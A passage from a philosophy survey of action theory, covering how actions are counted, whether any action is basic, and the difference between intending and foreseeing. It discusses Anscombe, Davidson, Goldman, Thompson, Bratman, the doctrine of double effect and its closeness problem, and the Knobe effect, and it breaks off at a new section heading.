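A third view, which Thomson, Irving Thalberg and Carl Ginet have defended in different forms, is that an act with a distant result is a larger event that contains a smaller act. The queen's killing the king contains her moving her hand, the poison taking effect and the king's death. Her moving her hand is part of the killing, as a kitchen is part of a house, so the two are neither identical nor wholly distinct.

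This view handles the case of Ned's piano playing well. His putting Dolly to sleep contains his playing and Dolly's falling asleep, while his waking Molly contains the same playing and Molly's waking up. The two acts overlap but are not identical, and only the playing woke Molly. The view also explains the direction of "by" in such cases, since we do the larger thing by doing the part. But saying "hello" loudly has no obvious extra part to distinguish it from saying "hello", and the view still has to account for the queen who dies too soon.

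Beardsley's mixed rule, on which only causal generation yields a distinct act, divides acts in almost the same way. In *Actions and Events*, he counts two events as one only if they have the same subject, place and time, and their descriptions belong to the same "modification set", such as reddening, reddening slowly and reddening in July. He therefore counts saying "hello" and saying it loudly as one event. But a single greeting can then have a cause under one description that it lacks under another, so Beardsley has to give up the view that causal contexts are always extensional.

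David Charles finds another middle view in Aristotle, arguing that Aristotle would count actions by the capacities people use in them. On this view, moving your hands and moving them quickly are one action because they use the same capacity, but poisoning people is a different action because it uses other capacities. However, it is difficult to count capacities without first counting actions.

### Actions in progress

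The disputes so far concern completed actions. The time of a killing looks less puzzling when we ask what someone *is doing*. Suppose a man mixes a cake and puts it in the oven, where it bakes for forty minutes. We readily say that he was baking a cake before there was a baked cake, and this could be true even if the cake never got baked.

*Events, Processes, and the Time of a Killing* treats the killing of the king as a process like this one. The queen acts in its early stage, and the poison later takes effect without her. We can say she *was killing* him before he died, without saying that she *had killed* him. If she dies first, the process goes on but she no longer takes part in it. "She was killing him" may still sound odd, but perhaps only because most killings are quick.

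On this view, the queen's own action is only one stage of the killing, so Anscombe would not get the single action she wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a version closer to hers. An acorn comes before the oak it grows into, but they are the same organism. In the same way, the man's moving his arm might come before his poisoning the inhabitants, and the two descriptions would refer to stages of one action.

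This is attractive for the poisoning, which takes time. It works less well lower down the series, where the man moves his arm and operates the pump over the same period. So stages may explain why we hesitate over when an action happened, but they don't explain all the differences between descriptions.

### One list of intentional actions

How much does the dispute matter if we only want to know what the man at the pump did intentionally? We can translate what Anscombe and Davidson say into Goldman's terms:

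- *One action:* what he did is intentional under the description D.
- *Many acts:* his act-tree includes an act of type D, his action plan includes D, and he did it more or less as he planned.

The last condition excludes cases like the gunman and the pigs. For the man who wants to kill the party chiefs and also beats out a rhythm for fun, the translation gives the following list.

| Description D | Does the question "Why?" apply? | Is D in his plan? |
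|---|---|---|
| moves his arm | Yes: to operate the pump | Yes, as a means |
| operates the pump | Yes: to replenish the supply | Yes, as a means |
| replenishes the supply | Yes: to poison the inhabitants | Yes, as a means |
| poisons the inhabitants | Yes: so that better men will rule | Yes, as a means to a further end |
| beats out a rhythm | Yes: for fun | Yes, on another branch |
| casts a shadow on the rockery | No: he knows of it only by seeing it | No |

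For the hired man who is only doing his job, the answer for poisoning the inhabitants changes to "no" in both columns.

Anscombe and Goldman can still list different things as intentional if they disagree about intention itself. Anscombe may require the man to know that he is replenishing the supply, while Goldman requires only that replenishing it be part of his plan and go as expected. This disagreement does not depend on how they count actions, since Davidson counts them as Anscombe does but rejects her requirement.

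Some differences remain after the translation, including one about how many things the man did. Everyone can agree on how many *kinds* of thing he did, but Goldman and Davidson disagree about how many act-tokens there were. Goldman thinks the number of act-tokens will help lawyers decide what counts as a separate offence. Anton Ford's "The Arithmetic of Intention" (2015) compares the method of Anscombe's book with that of Gottlob Frege's *Foundations of Arithmetic*. Frege pointed out that we can't say how many things someone is holding until we know what to count, since one pack of cards is also 52 cards. But specifying what to count doesn't settle the disagreement between Goldman and Davidson, because they are both counting act-tokens.

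The date of an action can matter too. Suppose a new law against killing kings takes effect the day after the queen pours the poison, while the king is still alive. If her killing him was the movement of her hand, she killed him before the law applied. If it lasted until his death, most of it took place under the new law. A court would probably consider the law's wording and what conduct it was meant to forbid, but it could not expect both sides to agree on when the killing took place.

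The two sides also describe causes differently. Someone contaminated the source, but the hired man would have pumped the same water at the same time if it had been clean. Goldman can say that the contamination was a cause of the man's poisoning the inhabitants but not of his pumping. Davidson has to say that it caused none of the man's actions but explains why his pumping was also a poisoning.

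## What makes an action basic, and whether any action is

However we count what the man at the pump did, the series starts with his moving his arm. If we ask him how he does that, he will probably say that he just moves it.

Arthur Danto called actions like this one basic. He started from cases in which someone does one thing by doing another that causes it, as when a woman moves a stone by pushing against it. He defined an action as basic if no other action of the agent's causes it. Danto did not want moving the stone to count as basic, but it seems to meet this definition, because her pushing causes only the stone's movement and generates, rather than causes, her action of moving it. Goldman complained of this confusion between causation and generation.

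If we amended the definition to say that an action is not basic when its result is an effect of something else the agent did, signalling a turn by raising an arm would still count as basic, because raising the arm does not cause the signalling. It is simpler to keep the definition in terms of "by" and then ask what "by doing something else" means.

People who think there is only one action have to be careful about calling it basic or complex. Michael Moore, who counts actions roughly as Davidson does, wrote of "the identity of complex actions with basic acts". In *Action and Aberration*, Hornsby finds this puzzling, because if basic acts are not complex, no complex action can be identical with one. Moore could avoid the difficulty by saying that the same action is basic under some descriptions and not under others.

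### The regress

If people did everything by doing something else, then to do one thing a person would have to do a second, to do the second a third, and so on forever. Philosophers have usually concluded that some actions must be basic, but they have given different reasons for thinking that the regress is vicious.

One reason to think some actions must be basic is that otherwise the agent would have to do infinitely many things. This is not obviously impossible, since someone who crosses a room crosses half of it, then half of what is left, and so on, and still reaches the other side. If Davidson is right about how to count actions, the series also consists only of infinitely many descriptions of one action, which need not take the agent any extra effort.

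Danto argued that some actions must be basic. Otherwise there would always be something else to do first, and the beginning of an action would be "logically out of reach". This is right about actions done in steps, such as making an omelette, where breaking the eggs comes first. But a man who turns on a light by flipping a switch does not finish flipping the switch and then turn on the light. If he did an endless series of things all at once, he would not have to finish one before starting another, so the series would not prevent him from beginning.

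*Basic Action and Practical Knowledge* (Small 2018) gives a better argument, about what an agent knows how to do. I may know that I can make a Gibson by mixing a Martini and adding a cocktail onion, but I can't put this knowledge into practice unless I also know how to mix a Martini. If all I know about mixing a Martini is that I can do it by doing some third thing, I have the same problem again. Even an infinite amount of this kind of knowledge wouldn't help. Similarly, if each person in a row can lend ten pounds only after borrowing it from the next, I won't get any money, however long the row is, unless somebody already has some.

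This version of the regress does seem vicious. It shows that an agent must know how to do some things without relying on knowledge of the form "I can do this by doing that". But it doesn't show what these things are or how big they are. As Small points out, it also doesn't show that her action in doing one of them has no means and ends within it.

### The baseball pitch

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses of "basic" and applies them to pitching a baseball. In the first sense, an action is basic in know-how if the agent does not know how to do it by doing some other type of action. For example, a pitcher may be unable to make the exact arm movement of a pitch unless she is throwing a ball, in which case her pitch is basic in this sense.

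In the second sense, an action is basic if no other particular action causes it. Davidson and Goldman would both say that the movement of the pitcher's hand causes the flight of the ball but not her pitching, which would make the pitch causally basic. In the third sense, an action is basic if the agent does not use any other particular action as a means to it. The pitch is not basic in this sense, since the pitcher pitches by moving her arm.

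So two people who disagree about whether pitching is basic may have different questions in mind. The argument about the Gibson supports basic actions in the first sense. Michael Thompson and Douglas Lavin attack the idea of basic actions in the third sense, which concerns means and ends.

The second and third senses may be more closely related than Davidson and Goldman allow. Most philosophers think that the means *constitutes* the further action, as flipping the switch constitutes illuminating the room. Kelley argues in *How to perform a nonbasic action* that the means can instead *cause* the further action, so mental actions such as judging and deciding can count as things we do by taking means. For example, a woman might decide whether to take a job by listing the points for and against it. Writing the list is not itself deciding, but it may cause her to decide, and she still decides by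 writing it.

### Movements, tryings and practised wholes

Danto, Davidson and Goldman all gave bodily movements as their main examples of basic actions. This choice is attractive because it separates what the agent contributes from what the rest of the world contributes. It also fits how we ordinarily think about simple actions. *Causing Things and Doing Things* attributes to the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré the assumption that we understand some "simple doings" without any idea of causing something. Presumably, raising an arm is one of these and killing someone is not.

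H. A. Prichard, Brian O'Shaughnessy and, in her early work, Hornsby thought that even moving a finger was too complex to be a basic action. If my fingers are suddenly paralysed and I don't know it, I can try to move one and fail. I seem to do just what I would have done if my fingers had been working, so perhaps trying is all that I ever do directly. O'Shaughnessy argued that people *try* to do even the things they find easy, though it may sound wrong to say so. Suppose an onlooker has reason to think that the agent will fail. She can truly say "he is trying to move his finger", whether or not he succeeds. Her doubts make no difference to what he does, so he must also be trying when nobody has any doubts.

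This is a good argument that we try whenever we act intentionally, but it doesn't show that we move our fingers *by* trying to. Someone who asked how to move her finger would learn nothing from the answer "try to move it". In her early work Hornsby also identified the trying with the action, in which case trying isn't something else the agent does. It's plausible that tryings come first in the causal order, but trying isn't a means in the way that flipping a switch is.

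Other philosophers, by contrast, count whole practised actions as basic. Berent Enç's example is tying a shoelace, which an adult who intends to do it doesn't have to work out how to do. Kieran Setiya describes a musician who used to play C sharp by placing his fingers in a certain way and can now simply play it. On this view, as on Goldman's, which actions are basic differs from person to person and changes as people learn.

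Davidson could still call these actions bodily movements, because he allowed "moving my fingers in just the way required to tie my shoelaces" as a description of a bodily movement. But most of us can't describe this movement without mentioning the laces, and we learned to make it by learning to tie them. Small thinks this is typical, and that we gain control of our bodies by learning to walk, reach and pick things up. If he is right, we abstract the bare raising of an arm, which philosophers use as their simplest example, from these more familiar actions.

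Annette Baier had already objected to treating bodily movements as the basic actions in *Ways and Means* (1972). She thought Danto and Goldman were giving the same kind of analysis, and that the incoherences in Goldman's idea of level-generation were "endemic" to that kind of analysis. She wanted a test that would pick out "a more interesting class of actions" than bodily movements and help explain how actions are related to intentions. She seems to have had in mind the exercise of learned abilities. She says, for instance, that we speak more naturally of "knowing how" when talking about techniques and skills than about the particular achievements they make possible.

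Baier also complained that philosophers invent effects and abilities to suit their theories. It is strange to say that a man who coughed brought about a cough, as if the cough were a product of something else he did. It is equally strange to treat getting one's feet wet as an exercise of a general ability to *get* things. She wanted to distinguish genuine effects from genuine competences. This is a fair complaint about Danto's starting point. Pushing a stone has an effect on the stone, but we can't assume that every action has this structure.

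### What people never get wrong

Amaya's proposal in *Slip-Proof Actions* offers a way to find out which competences are genuine. He proposes that an action is basic for an agent if and only if she cannot slip in performing it. By a slip he means a mistake in which someone does the wrong thing given what she intends and believes at the time. For example, she clears the breakfast table and puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge. Amaya thinks that slips come from faulty plans, in which one step replaces another, two steps change places, or a step drops out. On this view, an agent cannot slip in performing an action that has no steps.

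Amaya's evidence comes mainly from speech. An English speaker may say "Freudian flip" when she means "Freudian slip", but she won't say "Sreudian slip", because English words do not begin with that combination of sounds. The linguist Victoria Fromkin used such patterns to argue that speakers assemble what they say from small units of sound. Amaya concludes that uttering one of these units is a basic action for a fluent speaker, though it may not be for someone learning the language, who has to think about where to put her tongue.

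Skilled typists' errors provide evidence against the view that basic actions are bodily movements. A typist who hits *w* instead of *e* normally uses her ring finger, which is the correct finger for *w*, and not her middle finger, which is the correct one for *e*. She has chosen the wrong key but used the right finger for it. Amaya infers that her basic action is the keystroke, not the movement of the finger.

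He also uses slips to argue against a view that Hornsby once held. She thought that putting a thought into a sentence was basic for speakers, because they know what they want to say and leave the choice of words to processes they are not aware of. But people sometimes catch themselves just before they say the wrong word. This suggests that they have some awareness of which words they have chosen before they hear themselves say them.

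Amaya's test has the advantage that we can apply it by watching people, without trusting their opinions about which of their actions are basic. But it may pick out reliable actions rather than basic ones. He explains the absence of certain slips by years of practice, and practice could make a step very reliable without its ceasing to be a step. Suppose a pilot has checked the fuel before every flight for thirty years and never forgotten to. It doesn't follow that preparing for take-off has become basic for her. Amaya could reply that she has been lucky or careful, and that she *could* still forget. But then we need to know which mistakes are possible, as well as which ones people make.

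### Halfway across the yard

Thompson argues that no action is basic, because every intentional action begins with a smaller one. Suppose a man intentionally pushes a stone across a yard, along a certain path. He must also push it to the middle of the path, and when he sets off he can say "I'm pushing it to the middle" as truly as "I'm pushing it across". Thompson thinks he also pushes it to the middle intentionally. If a curtain hid the second half of the yard, we could ask the man why he was pushing the stone to the middle, and he could answer that he was pushing it all the way across.

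This answer explains one thing the man is doing by citing another, as Anscombe's man at the pump does. So pushing the stone to the middle looks like a means to pushing it across. But we can divide the first half of the path in the same way, and then the first quarter, without reaching a push that has no smaller push within it. Thompson extends the argument to bodily movements, since raising an arm takes it from one position to another. Small notes that the argument should also apply to actions that involve no movement. If a woman waits for a bus from noon until 12:07, she first waits until 12:02.

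Setiya replies that the man needn't care whether the stone goes through the middle of the path, and that its doing so is a foreseen consequence of what he intends, not a means to it. But "consequence" is an odd word here, because the stone reaches the middle before it reaches the other side, and getting it to the middle is part of getting it across. The difficulty is clearer in the bus example, because the woman might have taken a different route to the bus stop but could not have waited until 12:07 without waiting until 12:02.

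Hornsby, in *Basic Activity*, distinguishes an action, which is a completed event, from the activity that goes on while someone is acting. If we film a man buttering toast, we can stop the film at any point, and the later we stop it, the more buttering we will have seen. It doesn't follow that he intentionally did a different thing for each point where we could have stopped. She thinks Thompson makes this mistake when he treats arbitrary stretches of one activity as a series of actions.

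She adds that the man with the stone may not know where these stretches end. If we told him to push the stone to a point we had picked at random along the path, he would have to find out where that point was, but he didn't need to know this to push the stone across the yard. She also describes a runner, Clare, who sets out with no distance in mind and decides after a quarter of a mile to run a mile. Clare runs a mile intentionally, but she didn't run the first quarter of a mile because she was running a mile.

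Clare's case is a good counterexample to the claim that every intentional action begins with a part that the agent does for the sake of the whole. The point about the man's knowledge is less decisive, because even if he may not be able to say which flowerpot is level with the middle of the path, he surely knows that he will push the stone halfway before pushing it the rest of the way.

But this knowledge is no use to him. If someone doesn't know how to make an omelette, it helps to tell her to break some eggs first, but not to tell her to do some of the omelette-making first and then the rest. Small uses this comparison against Lavin, who defends a version of Thompson's argument, and I think it shows what is wrong with treating the halves as means. Amaya makes the related point that an action can be divisible without the agent having divided it. Even if Thompson is right that the man pushes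 the stone halfway intentionally, the man doesn't need to know how to push it halfway before he can know how to push it across, so Thompson's endless series is not the vicious one.

### A bystander to one's own fingers

Lavin gives a different argument in *Must There Be Basic Action?* (2013). We can set it out as follows:

1. When an agent performs a non-basic action, she carries it forward by doing other things intentionally, as the man poisons the household by operating the pump.
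2. A basic action also takes time, so it must consist of smaller happenings.
3. By definition, the agent does not perform a basic action by doing anything else, so these happenings are not things she does intentionally.
4. She is therefore related to the progress of her basic action as a bystander and not as an agent.
5. If every action depended on basic actions, this would be true of everything anyone did.

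Lavin accepts that we are sometimes estranged from our actions, but thinks we can't always be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the estrangement he describes to that of Marx's labourers from their labour. Lavin also argues that this estrangement would leave us without the special knowledge of our own actions that Anscombe described. He is arguing against the causal theory of action, which requires a point at which an action is just a bodily movement with the right mental cause.

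Some philosophers' descriptions of skill make his worry easier to understand. Helen Steward writes that when she types, her fingers "just get on with the job by themselves". Small asks how an intention to tie a shoelace could guide someone's fingers if the intention included nothing about how to tie it. It seems the intention could only set them going. The person would then be like someone who slams her hand on a table and knocks down a long line of dominoes, but can only watch in horror after the first one falls.

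Hornsby and Kim Frost both reply that activities such as walking or buttering toast are basic. In these activities, people exercise skill and thought without choosing means at each moment. The man buttering toast moves his knife along the bread and back to the butter, but he does not intend each movement separately. Hornsby therefore gives a modest account of doing something "just like that", on which someone who knows how to walk and which way the park is can start walking there without finding out anything more. Small objects that this either renames the problem or leaves the walker as much a bystander to her steps as before.

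Small himself argues that a basic action does have means and ends within it, but of a special kind. When you make a cheese and pickle sandwich, you can understand buttering the bread, cutting the cheese and spreading the pickle without knowing about the sandwich. An expert skier makes a short turn by extending her legs sharply and shifting her weight, but she understands these movements only as parts of such a turn. She knows the whole before the parts, whereas a beginner has to put the turn together from its parts. The expert can exaggerate one of the movements to show a friend how to do it, or deliberately put her weight on the wrong ski to let him win a race. Small takes this as evidence that the movements are her own doing and don't just happen to her.

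The evidence is not conclusive, because in these cases the skier has a special reason to think about the parts. Amaya considers a fluent speaker who slows down a sound to teach someone else to pronounce it. He concludes only that she has two ways of making the sound, one basic and one not.

The argument that made Small's answer seem necessary also has a problem. Anscombe's man doesn't know which muscles he is contracting, and nobody thinks this makes him a bystander to his pumping. Small accepts that an agent can be ignorant of many details, but says she must be in touch with the ones that matter to the result. But the muscle contractions matter to the result too. The woman with the shoelace differs from the woman with the dominoes because she can stop, tighten a loop or start again if the knot goes wrong. She can do this by keeping track of the knot, without keeping track of every finger.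 So even if she doesn't intend the parts, it doesn't follow that she is a bystander to the whole.

### Basic for this agent

The argument about the Gibson requires only that, whenever an agent can act at all, she can do some things without relying on knowledge of a means. According to Small, Lavin accepts this and denies only that such an action could lack means and ends. Thompson's argument does not rule this out either. So an action can still be basic relative to a particular agent and the skills she has now.

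This notion seems enough to tell simple intentions from complex ones. Suppose a beginner and an expert each type the word "the". The beginner intends to type it by finding three letters and pressing each with a finger he has to choose. The expert intends to type it by making three keystrokes, and her plan no longer specifies which fingers to use. Her intention is simpler than his, even if their fingers make the same movements. We don't need to settle whether a keystroke has a first half, because no one would plan to press a key halfway and then the rest of the way.

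We can use the relative notion to identify the action a plan starts with, but not what else the agent intends to do by it. Moving a hand is basic both for Goldman's chess player Jasper and for a beginner who makes the same move without noticing the checkmate, so the difference between their intentions must come from what each of them wants. The relative notion also does not require basic actions to be bodily movements, so we can ask what would be basic for a computer program.

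Whether an action is basic for someone does not always have a sharp answer. Small thinks that the beginner's and the expert's ways of knowing how to turn on skis differ only in degree, so there may be no particular day on which the turn becomes basic for a learner. An action can also stop being basic. If an expert typist sprains her ring finger, she may have to decide for a week which finger to use for *w*, and during that week she types a *w* by doing something else.

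## Which results of an action are intended

Anscombe's question "Why?" and Goldman's action plans gave the same list of intentional descriptions for the man at the pump. His case is easy in one respect, because he admits that he wants the people in the house dead. An agent who kills people but doesn't want to admit that she intends to has a motive to describe her plan more carefully.

Philosophers usually discuss which results of an action are intended by comparing two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians in order to demoralise the enemy. A strategic bomber destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the civilians who live beside it. Suppose that both raids kill the same number of people, that both pilots are certain of this beforehand, and that both have the end of winning the war. The terror bomber kills the civilians as a means to that end. The strategic bomber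 foresees the deaths as a side effect, but doesn't aim at them as an end or a means. Delaney (2006), in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes a standard test, on which part of a plan is a means if it helps to cause the end or an earlier stage of the plan. The civilian deaths are a means in the terror bomber's plan because they help to lower enemy morale, but not in the strategic bomber's plan, because they don't help to destroy the factory.

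We might also ask each pilot whether he would still fly if he learned that no civilians would die. Jonathan Bennett noticed that even the strategic bomber might then stay at home. He believes that he can't hit the factory without killing people, so if he hears that nobody will die, he may infer that his bombs will miss. We therefore have to ask what each pilot would do if he changed his mind only about the deaths and what they would lead to. The strategic bomber would still fly, because he would still expect to destroy the factory, but the terror bomber would stay at home because he would no longer expect to lower morale.

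The bombers became famous because of the doctrine of double effect. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) discusses a version on which we have stronger reasons not to pursue a good when we intend a harm as a means to it than when we merely foresee the harm. Di Nucci, in *Double Effect and Terror Bombing*, argues that the example can't support the doctrine because it includes too little about the pilots' minds and the worlds they act in. If we judge the pilots differently, we may be reacting to details we have added ourselves. But even someone who rejects the doctrine needs to know whether the terror bomber intends to kill anyone, and this is harder to show than it looks.

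### The bomber who needs only appearances

Bennett imagined a terror bomber who denies that she intends any deaths. She argues that she wants the enemy to surrender, and for that the civilians only need to *seem* dead until the war is over. If they came back to life afterwards, her plan would have worked just as well. She concludes that their actual deaths are a side effect, which she regrets.

This is the closeness problem. Her excuse seems absurd because death is so close to what she admits to intending, but it is hard to say what "close" means. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) discusses the threat the problem poses to humanitarian law's distinction between terror bombing and strategic bombing.

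A simple reply is that she chose to make the civilians seem dead by killing them. Delaney points out that she could have considered holograms or mind-altering drugs, but she adopted killing as her means. *Plans and their Accomplishment* gives the same answer, and adds that it won't work for more sophisticated cases. It may not work for this case either, because a careful bomber will say that she made the civilians seem dead by injuring them so badly that they couldn't move. The injuries were also fatal, but that didn't help to make the civilians seem dead.

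Delaney describes a case, invented by Mark Johnston, in which the deaths are plainly not a means. The enemy's leaders are in an impregnable fortress, and their screens show them only whether nuclear weapons have gone off over civilian targets. They will surrender if they see that the weapons have gone off. Their opponents detonate the weapons over a town. The explosions cause the surrender, and the deaths, which the leaders never see, do not contribute to it.

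On Anscombe's and Davidson's view, setting off the bombs over the town was the same action as killing the people in it. But the bomber may have intended that action under only one of these descriptions, as Hamlet did when he killed Polonius. We therefore cannot use Anscombe's way of counting actions to show that the bomber intended to kill.

### What is too close?

Philippa Foot introduced the word "closeness" in a case about potholers. A large man gets stuck in the mouth of a cave with his head outside, trapping the others inside as flood water rises. They can escape only by blasting him out with dynamite. Foot thought it would be ridiculous for them to argue that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She admitted that it would be difficult to say where the line falls. In *The Closeness Problem*, Stuchlik (2021) explains that defenders of double effect need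 a criterion of closeness, because an agent need hardly ever intend harm if intentions are fine-grained enough, and that a good criterion has proved extremely hard to state.

FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, bases the criterion on the difference between causing something and constituting it. When dynamite blows a man to pieces, his being in pieces is a way of being dead, not a cause of his death as an infected wound might be. The destruction of the factory, by contrast, causes the deaths of the people nearby. This difference explains why the potholers' excuse is so bad, but it doesn't seem to help with Johnston's case, since an explosion over a town causes deaths rather than constituting them.

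The line can also be drawn too widely. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes someone who can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at him from close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that she may intend only to incapacitate him, while foreseeing that he will die. But if death is too close to being blown up for the potholers to intend one without the other, why can she intend to hit the attacker with a flame-thrower without intending his death? Someone who accepts her excuse and rejects theirs may be relying on a moral difference, that the attacker deserves less protection than the man in the cave, which is not evidence of what anyone intended.

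Delaney warns against the temptation to "backsolve", which is to decide first which actions are permissible and then sort their effects into intended and foreseen so as to get that result. This is circular if the doctrine of double effect is supposed to tell us what is permissible. He therefore rejects a rule that would settle Johnston's case by stipulation. Under this rule, if someone does something to make people appear dead, and foresees that it will kill them, we should *treat* her as intending their deaths when we apply the doctrine. Delaney objects that we had a concept of intention before we had the doctrine, and shouldn't alter the concept to improve the doctrine's results.

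Delaney himself suggests that some intentions come only in bundles. An intention to detonate nuclear weapons over a town might include killing the inhabitants as a part, or it might be one that no rational person could have without also intending to kill them. He applies this only where we feel that the two results are very close, because otherwise the strategic bomber would intend everything he foresaw. Delaney concedes that this feeling is vague and that nobody has replaced it with a precise standard, so he gives closeness only qualified support. It's also doubtful whether his suggestion avoids backsolving. The terror bomber claims not to feel that the results are inseparable, and if the rest of us do, that may be partly because we disapprove of her.

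### Involving people in a plan

Warren Quinn tried to do without the notion of closeness. He replaced the question of whether the agent intends the harm with the question of whether she deliberately involves people in something because their involvement will serve her purpose, and they are harmed as a result. He called this *direct agency*. Even if the terror bomber claims to intend only that the civilians seem dead, she certainly intends bombs to go off among them. The strategic bomber has no use for the civilians and would be glad if they had moved away.

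Fischer and colleagues test Quinn's definition with a story. Jack is in a library and wants to be alone with Mary so that he can ask her out, but Sam is sitting nearby. Jack gets Sam to leave by lying to him about music at a coffeehouse. Jack knows that drunk drivers are racing on the road there and foresees that one of them will kill Sam, and one does. Quinn's definition makes this direct agency, because Jack deliberately involved Sam in something that served Jack's purpose, and Sam was harmed by it. Yet Sam's death looks like a side effect, as the deaths beside the factory do, because Jack only needed Sam to be somewhere else.

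Quinn could reply that the harm has to come from the very thing that served the agent's purpose. Sam's absence from the library helped Jack, but the drive killed Sam. The terror bomber, however, needed the civilians only to seem dead, which she might have achieved with Hollywood special effects. So the definition covers Jack if we read it loosely, but a reading strict enough to exclude him also excludes the bomber. To fix this, we would have to say how close the useful thing must be to the harm, which is the question Quinn wanted to avoid.

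Under Quinn's definition, whether agency is direct or indirect can also depend on luck. Fischer and colleagues describe a terror bomber who aims at a school, misses and hits a hospital. What she intended for the children in the school never happened, so it harmed no one, and her agency therefore counts as indirect. But bad aim does not plausibly make her a different kind of agent.

*Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* distinguishes several versions of the objection and argues that the strongest is a dilemma that nobody has solved. This is a problem for the doctrine of double effect, but less of one for the distinction between means and side effects. A bomber who needs civilians only to look dead still intends that they lie motionless in the ruins, while the strategic bomber does not. We can accept that she doesn't strictly intend their deaths without thinking any better of her,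 since Anscombe's example of the hired man shows that an unintended killing can still be murder. A law against directing attacks at civilians would also apply to her, whether or not she needed them to die.

### Two targets

So far we have assumed that if someone does a thing intentionally, she intends to do it. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, calls this the Simple View and argues that it is false.

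Bratman imagines an ambidextrous man playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target, and he gets a reward for hitting either one. The games are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets. He knows this, but the targets are hard to hit, so he shoots at both to improve his chances. Suppose he hits the left-hand target in just the way he was trying to. He hit it intentionally, so according to the Simple View he intended to hit it. But he was trying in exactly the same way to hit the right-hand target, so he must have intended to hit that one too. He would then have had two intentions that he knew he couldn't carry out together. Bratman thinks that this is irrational, like intending to spend all of tomorrow in Paris and all of tomorrow in Rome. Since the player is sensible, Bratman concludes that he intended to *try* to hit each target but didn't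 intend to hit either. On this account, a "guiding desire" to hit each target directed his aim.

Hugh McCann objected that this gives us too many states that are nearly intentions. Bratman accepts that the player shoots "with the intention of" hitting the left-hand target, but has to say that the phrase is ambiguous and doesn't here report an intention to hit it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Intention* explains, we could instead say that guiding desires *are* intentions, and that the demand for consistency allows exceptions. Having two intentions that can't both succeed is usually a mistake, but not when we are knowingly hoping for just one success. Richard Holton and others say that the player has a *partial* intention to hit each target, much as someone can partly believe that it will rain.

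The disagreement partly depends on the role we give intentions. For Bratman, an intention settles what we are going to do, so that we can plan around it. The player hasn't settled on hitting the left-hand target, and he would be foolish to promise a friend that he will. But the thought of hitting it governs how he moves his left hand, and Goldman's action plans capture this guiding role. The player's plan includes hitting each target as a possible way of winning. This seems to be enough for deciding under which descriptions a past action was intentional, even if Bratman is right that a plan for the future has to meet a stricter standard.

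The same entry gives another reason to reject the Simple View. The entry holds that someone in the position of Anscombe's hired man poisons the household intentionally, though he neither intends nor wants to. Anscombe denied that he does so intentionally. Neither side thinks he was trying to poison anyone, but they disagree about whether "intentionally" covers something a person does knowingly but doesn't care about.

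### The chairman and the environment

In the first of two experiments reported in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, Knobe (2003) asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a case like this. The vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. Knobe gave other people, chosen at random, a second version that differed only in having "help" in place of "harm".

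Of those who read the first version, 82% said that the chairman intentionally harmed the environment, while only 23% of those who read the second said that he intentionally helped it. Yet he was completely indifferent to the side effect in both stories.

To check that the effect didn't come from how people see companies, Knobe gave 42 people a story about a lieutenant who sends a squad to the top of a hill and cares only about taking it. In one version, the order moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire and saves them. The results were similar. In the first version, 77% said that he intentionally put the soldiers in danger, while in the second only 30% said that he intentionally took them out of it.

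Many later studies have found the same asymmetry, now known as the Knobe effect. Knobe and Bertram Malle had earlier concluded that people call a result intentional only when the agent was trying to bring it about, but Knobe came to think this conclusion too hasty. Alfred Mele had held that nobody brings about a side effect intentionally, but he withdrew the claim after reading an early version of the paper.

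Knobe also asked how much blame or praise the agent deserved, on a scale from 0 to 6. Across the two experiments, people gave an average of 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise, and those who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional. Knobe suggested that this difference between blame and praise might explain why people call bad side effects intentional more often than good ones. The correlation of 0.53 fits this suggestion, but it would also fit the more traditional idea that people blame the chairman more *because* they think he acted intentionally.

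*The Knobe Effect*, a review, divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman belong to the second group. They accept that people talk the way Knobe found, but doubt that this shows what the concept is. In their view, "He didn't harm it intentionally" sounds like an excuse, so people who think the chairman has no excuse will avoid saying it. Knobe replies that his results show that moral considerations play an important role in how people use the word "intentionally".

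Other explanations do not appeal to blame. Machery (2008), in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, compares pairs of stories that differ only in the side effect, which is not always a moral one. In one story, a man who wants the largest drink in the shop learns that it now costs a dollar more, and says he doesn't care. In another, he learns that it comes in a special cup, and doesn't care about that either. People are much more likely to say that he intentionally paid the extra dollar than that he intentionally got the cup, although nobody blames him for paying. Machery suggests that we regard a cost as something a person accepts to get a benefit. Harm to the environment is a cost of the chairman's programme, whereas help is an extra benefit.

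Holton (2011), in *Norms and the Knobe effect*, starts instead from what it takes to break or follow a rule. If I know that a rule forbids what I am doing and do it anyway, I break the rule intentionally. But if I happen to do what a rule requires, without being influenced by it, I don't follow it intentionally. The chairman knowingly violates a norm in the first story and merely happens to comply with one in the second. The account is attractive because, if it is right, there is a real difference between the two chairmen, and people who judge them differently needn't be making a mistake or letting anger affect their answers. But it is less obvious what norm the man with the expensive drink has broken.

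Knobe wrote that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal", and that we might decide that side effects are never intentional, whatever people say. But his results count against philosophers who claim to be describing the ordinary concept. They count against Anscombe's verdict on the hired man, for example, since most of the people in the park would probably have said that he poisoned the household intentionally. Her verdict may still be right for her purposes. She wanted to know which descriptions an agent could explain by giving a reason for acting, and the chairman has no reason for harming the environment, only a reason for the programme that harms it.

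These answers also don't show that people think the chairman *intended* to harm the environment. Knobe asked whether he harmed it "intentionally", and if Bratman is right, we can apply that word where we wouldn't apply "intended". Using the adverb to justify blame also risks circularity. If we call a side effect intentional partly because we already blame the agent for it, we can't then defend the blame by saying that he acted intentionally.

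### Trolleys and trees

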